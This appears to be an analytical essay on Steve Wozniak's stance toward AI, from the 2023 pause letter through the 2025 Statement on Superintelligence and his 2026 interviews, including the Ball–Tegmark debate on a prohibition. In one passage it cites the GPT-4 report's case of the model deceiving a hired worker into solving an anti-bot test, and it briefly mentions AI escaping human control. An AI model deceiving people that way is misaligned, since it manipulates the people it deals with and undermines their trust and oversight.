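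### Who would stop, and why?

Gates questioned within days whether a pause was practical. "I don't really understand who they're saying could stop," he told Reuters in early April, and he asked whether every country would agree to stop, "and why to stop" (Rigby, *Bill Gates says calls to pause AI won't 'solve challenges'*). In May he told ABC that pausing only the "good guys" would probably be self-defeating. His objection could be right even though he had co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer. He and Wozniak both worried about criminals with AI, but Gates concluded that well-meaning developers had to stay ahead of them.

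That conclusion applies better to some kinds of misuse than others. A stronger AI can help a company find security holes in its software before attackers do. It does less for a mother who gets a phone call in a faked version of her daughter's voice, unless somebody builds a defence and gets it to her. Wozniak was wrong when he told CNN that nobody had used AI to spot the wording of fraudulent messages, since email providers had filtered spam with machine learning for years, but he had a point that most of the money was being spent on other things.

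FLI's FAQs answer each of Gates's questions. They say the pause would apply to the very small number of developers who could train models beyond GPT-4. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the drafters had cited, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that "more powerful than GPT4" was unclear. FLI suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run. It also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. This is a reasonable reply, but FLI also admitted that the governance work would take longer than six months, and a pause long enough to finish that work might also be long enough for rivals to catch up.

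Fortune reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, called the situation "sort of a collective action problem". Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. Wozniak's example of an imaginary company across the street from Apple illustrated the same problem, and the moratorium in the letter was an answer to it, but only within one country. When CNN asked Wozniak whether global regulation was possible, he said there "never can be" any. If he was right, a national moratorium could work only while the leading labs were in countries willing to impose one. The lack of global regulation would weaken his own proposals less, because one country can require labels and identity checks for the companies that operate there, even if some fraudsters call from elsewhere.

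LeCun objected to the idea of a pause itself. In an online conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that April, he argued that governments should regulate products that could hurt people and leave research alone. He thought human-level AI was decades away and compared designing its safety measures to designing seatbelts before anyone invented the car. Like Wozniak, he took the lack of fully self-driving cars as a sign that machines had far to go.

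The seatbelt comparison doesn't work for fraud, because the products Wozniak was worried about were already in use. It is also doubtful for more capable systems. FLI pointed out in its FAQs that OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described how the model could trick a hired worker into solving a test meant to keep out bots. The example is small, but researchers could already study such behaviour without waiting for human-level AI. LeCun's distinction between products and research is more useful, and it fits Wozniak's stated reasons well. Someone concerned mainly with what people do with AI, and with who is held responsible, has more reason to regulate its sale and use than to halt the training of the next model.

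### No pause

The Guardian (2023) reported in September that the letter had drawn more than 30,000 signatories but had not led the labs to pause. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told the paper that a "race to the bottom" had kept technology executives from stopping.

He gave a more cheerful account in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023). "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause," he said. He mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down, without being called Luddites. He pointed to hearings in the US Senate and a recent poll in which two-thirds of Americans wanted some kind of pause.

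Tegmark's account of the letter's aim has some support from the time. In March FLI had already written that the proposal could "help channel the political will" for regulation, and Struckman and Kupiec heard much the same hope from signatories that spring. But the letter does call for an immediate pause, and Tegmark gave his account after it had failed to bring one about. It is harder to say how much the letter achieved. ChatGPT was already making politicians pay attention to AI, and some of the hearings would surely have happened anyway.

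Wozniak had expected the labs to carry on. He told the BBC in May that "the forces that drive for money usually win out", and that he found this rather sad.

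## The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence and Wozniak's remarks in 2026

On 22 October 2025, more than two and a half years after the pause letter, Wozniak's name appeared on another Future of Life Institute text, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only when scientists broadly agree that the work will proceed "safely and controllably" and when there is "strong public buy-in".

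The statement's short preamble first mentions the health and prosperity that AI tools may bring, then the leading companies' goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. It then lists what people fear from superintelligence: human economic obsolescence and disempowerment, losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, risks to national security, and even human extinction. The list does not include fraud and impersonation, Wozniak's main worries in May 2023.

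The signatories have little else in common. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch release that FLI's website now dates to March 2026, lists the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and five Nobel laureates. It also lists Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff; evangelical leaders; a papal adviser on AI; and Prince Harry and Meghan. Wozniak appears beside Richard Branson as a "business trailblazer".

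Reports from the first day give different totals for the statement's signatories. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* gives more than 800 public figures, while The Daily Beast gives more than 2,000 people. Both can be right, since the larger total isn't limited to public figures. The AI Safety Newsletter later reported over 50,000. The latest known count, from July 2026, is 71,390, including 5,000 who signed through a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

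In a poll FLI released alongside the statement, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark restated the 5% figure as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That overstates the result, because the 95% must include people with no opinion and may include some who would be happy with a regulated race.

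### A conditional prohibition

The prohibition in the 2025 statement differs from the pause in its scope, its length and how it would end. The pause would have stopped the labs from training their very next models for at least six months, while they and outside experts wrote safety rules. The prohibition applies only to superintelligence, so companies could go on training and selling better models as long as these were not likely to become superintelligent. It has no set length and would end only when both conditions were met.

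9to5Mac's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak supports an interim ban on AI superintelligence* therefore gets the condition right but makes the ban sound shorter than it might be. A reader commenting on the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post about the statement asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both conditions. Most people accept flying, and public buy-in doesn't require that nobody panics. But people came to trust aeroplanes largely by using them, and they couldn't get used to superintelligence that way while it was prohibited.

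Hinton and Mowshowitz were among those who signed the 2025 statement but not the 2023 letter. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz writes that the letter plainly called for restraining all further frontier models, whereas the statement concerns only work with a substantial chance of producing superintelligence. He adds that the statement's loudest opponents don't expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they are right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would hardly affect AI development in that time.

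Russell went further in a comment for FLI's release, calling the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for proper safety precautions, because the developers themselves see a significant risk of human extinction. This is a fair reading of the first condition, since drug companies also have to show that a medicine is safe before they can sell it, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. But it leaves out the second condition, public consent, which isn't a safety measure. The proposal would still prohibit a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe if the public didn't want it.

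### Dean Ball's objection

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House adviser, called the statement counterproductive. He debated it with Tegmark in November 2025, and the transcript is in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. Ball argued that a ban would require a legal definition of superintelligence, which would probably cover systems that people want. He imagined an AI that had solved the outstanding problems in mathematics, was better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, and sped up AI research, without posing the dangers that worry Tegmark.

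FLI's wording gives him some support. The preamble defines superintelligence as outperforming all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, but the launch release requires this only on "most" of them. Ball's hypothetical system might well meet the second definition but not the first.

Ball also said that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Under a prohibition, only a specially approved group could do that. He thought the resulting monopoly, perhaps a global one run by governments, could be dangerous too.

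Tegmark replied that the law wouldn't have to define superintelligence. Regulators would list the harms society won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or escaping human control, and a company would have to persuade independent experts that its system was safe enough. He compared this with the rules for nuclear reactors, where by his account a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it can start building. Ball answered that this was a licensing system. He doubted it would work for something as general as AI, because regulators approve an aeroplane largely by checking its parts against known standards. He also expected that industries threatened by AI would use the regulator to block it, for instance by demanding proof that a model would cost no jobs.

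Tegmark's reply handles the problem of definition well, since an inspector can ask whether a company controls its system without deciding what to call it, but it does so by departing from the statement he was defending. His independent experts could stand in for scientific consensus, but his scheme has no substitute for public buy-in. His answer to Ball's point about research is weaker. If a superintelligence might be dangerous while still in the laboratory, approval has to come before anyone builds it, and the evidence has to come from weaker systems. Ball and Tegmark would need to settle whether such evidence could ever be good enough.

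According to Mowshowitz, Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the statement had just read "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the part about waiting until superintelligence is "proven safe". This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, because he assumed the drafters had included the conditions as a concession to people like Ball. "Proven" is Ball's word, and the statement requires somewhat less than that, because scientists can broadly agree that something is safe enough without proof, as they do about vaccines.

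### No reason on record

Wozniak has given no reason on record for signing the statement. FLI's release quotes about a dozen other signatories on why they signed, including Prince Harry, Mary Robinson and the actor Stephen Fry. It names Wozniak twice but does not quote him on his reasons. He did not discuss the statement in his interviews of March and April 2026 either.

The reasons Wozniak gave in May 2023 don't explain why he signed the 2025 statement. He was then worried mainly about fraud, which doesn't require superintelligence. He may again have followed people he trusted, since Bengio and Russell signed both the 2023 open letter and the 2025 statement, but he hasn't said so.

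### Apple's fiftieth anniversary

Apple turned 50 on 1 April 2026, and Wozniak gave several interviews for the anniversary. On 23 March a CNN presenter asked what excited him and what scared him about AI. He named no fear, although he had signed the statement five months before. He joked that engineers had found out how to make a brain and that it "takes nine months", then explained why AI disappointed him. CNN's transcript, *Tech Giant Apple to Celebrate 50 Years Since Company's Founding* (2026), records him saying "I don't use AI much at all" and complaining that what he reads sounds "too dry and too perfect".

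When asked whether AI could eventually replace humans in some respects, Wozniak said he saw no sign yet that anyone understood the brain well enough to build a machine that has emotions and "wants to be a good person". He had made a similar argument in 2014. But he added, "You can't say something can't happen though with technology," and allowed that a machine might someday understand people as well as another person does. He had been much surer in Tampa three years earlier, when he said people would never let machines overtake them.

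He was blunter on Fox Business that week, saying "I am not a fan of AI" (*Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak says he's 'not a fan' of AI*). The full transcript, *Steve Wozniak's Warning* (2026), describes his tests, in which he would ask for the difference between two things and get a well-written account of each but no explanation of how they differed. This is a reasonable complaint about a product, but it rests on "a few tests", he seldom uses AI, and he didn't name the systems he had tried. It is also poor evidence about what AI can do, because a system can write dull prose and still be very good at programming.

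The title of that transcript refers to AI-powered scams, but Wozniak doesn't mention any in it. When the interviewer asked if there was something tragic about AI figuring so much out for people, he said that they become dependent on it, and on calculators too. In 2011 he had treated dependence as the reason nobody could ever turn the machines off. Now he was worried about losing control to companies rather than to machines. He was angry that software companies rent out their products and change or remove features as they like, and said, "You don't own it. You are owned."

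On Apple's 50th anniversary, the Reagan Foundation published an interview with Wozniak, *Happy 50th Birthday, Apple!* (2026). Asked about the next 50 years, he said, "I'm not a futurist." He said that when he was designing computers he could see about a year ahead, but his guesses about two years ahead were wrong. His best guess was that handheld devices much like today's would still be the key technology in people's lives.

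### "Actual intelligence"

Wozniak spoke at Grand Valley State University's commencement ceremonies in Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1 and 2 May 2026, and received an honorary doctorate. The graduates cheered when he told them, "You all have AI: actual intelligence," as quoted in WGVU's *The Woz at GVSU* (2026). In 2011, he had told graduates at another Michigan university that the androids were winning.

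The university's president, Philomena Mantella, was on the stage. In *Graduates cheered Steve Wozniak's affirmation of humans over AI. Leaders, pay attention*, Mantella (2026) contrasts the applause with the reception of other speakers that spring, including Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whom students at the University of Arizona jeered for calling AI inevitable. Mantella credits Wozniak with understanding the distinction between "labor", the tasks that machines can take over, and "talent", which includes judgement and the ability to build trust. The distinction may be useful, but it is Mantella's and doesn't appear in the published quotations from the speech. Wozniak's line is a pun. It was a kind thing to say to people about to look for work, but it gives them no reason to think that employers will prefer human intelligence to AI.

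He also said that it would "take an hour to talk about AI fully", according to PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again*. He was telling the audience that he was leaving most of his views out, so the speech is a poor guide to what he thinks about superintelligence.

Wozniak raised the subject of fraud again in June, at a conference in Zurich. A summary published with the transcript, *50 Years of Apple & the AI Future* (2026), reports that relatives had lost $400,000 to scams that used AI. It also reports that he argued AI won't replace human workers, because people have to check its output. But checking work usually takes fewer people than doing it, so a firm could keep its checkers and lay off everyone else.

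In August he took part in a panel at a vintage computer festival. CEOInterviews.AI's index of his appearances lists the subject as Apple's early history. By then other people in the industry were asking for a slowdown. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026 that asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in September. Wozniak is not known to have commented on either.

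### Unimpressed, but for a prohibition

On one reading, Wozniak can sensibly find AI disappointing and still want superintelligence prohibited, because his complaints are about products that the prohibition would not affect. He thinks nobody can rule out much smarter machines, and he admits that he is bad at predicting technology even two years ahead. He therefore has good reason to want the safety question settled before anyone builds such a machine, and he loses little by asking if superintelligence turns out to be far off. His disappointment also slightly strengthens the case, because a machine that misses what a person obviously meant by a question is unsuited to hold power over people, and would be even less suited if it were cleverer.

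The other reading is that his signature conflicts with what he seems to expect. Someone who thinks that machines can't replace people until science understands the brain, and that handheld devices will still matter most in 2076, can hardly believe that superintelligence is coming within the decade mentioned in the preamble. Yet by signing, he told the public that the danger is serious enough to need a prohibition now. The prohibition might also do real harm, if Ball is right that it would cover useful systems or create a monopoly. It would be odd to accept that harm to prevent something he doesn't expect to happen.

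The first reading fits his words better. He offered the forecast about handheld devices as a guess, right after explaining that his guesses go wrong. His doubts about replacing humans are also mostly about emotion and kindness, which superintelligence does not require. He can therefore doubt that a machine will ever care about people and still fear one that outthinks them, without contradicting himself. In 2018, however, he treated machines' lack of human understanding as a reason not to be scared. If he still thinks so, the second reading is closer to the truth, and his signature is harder to explain.
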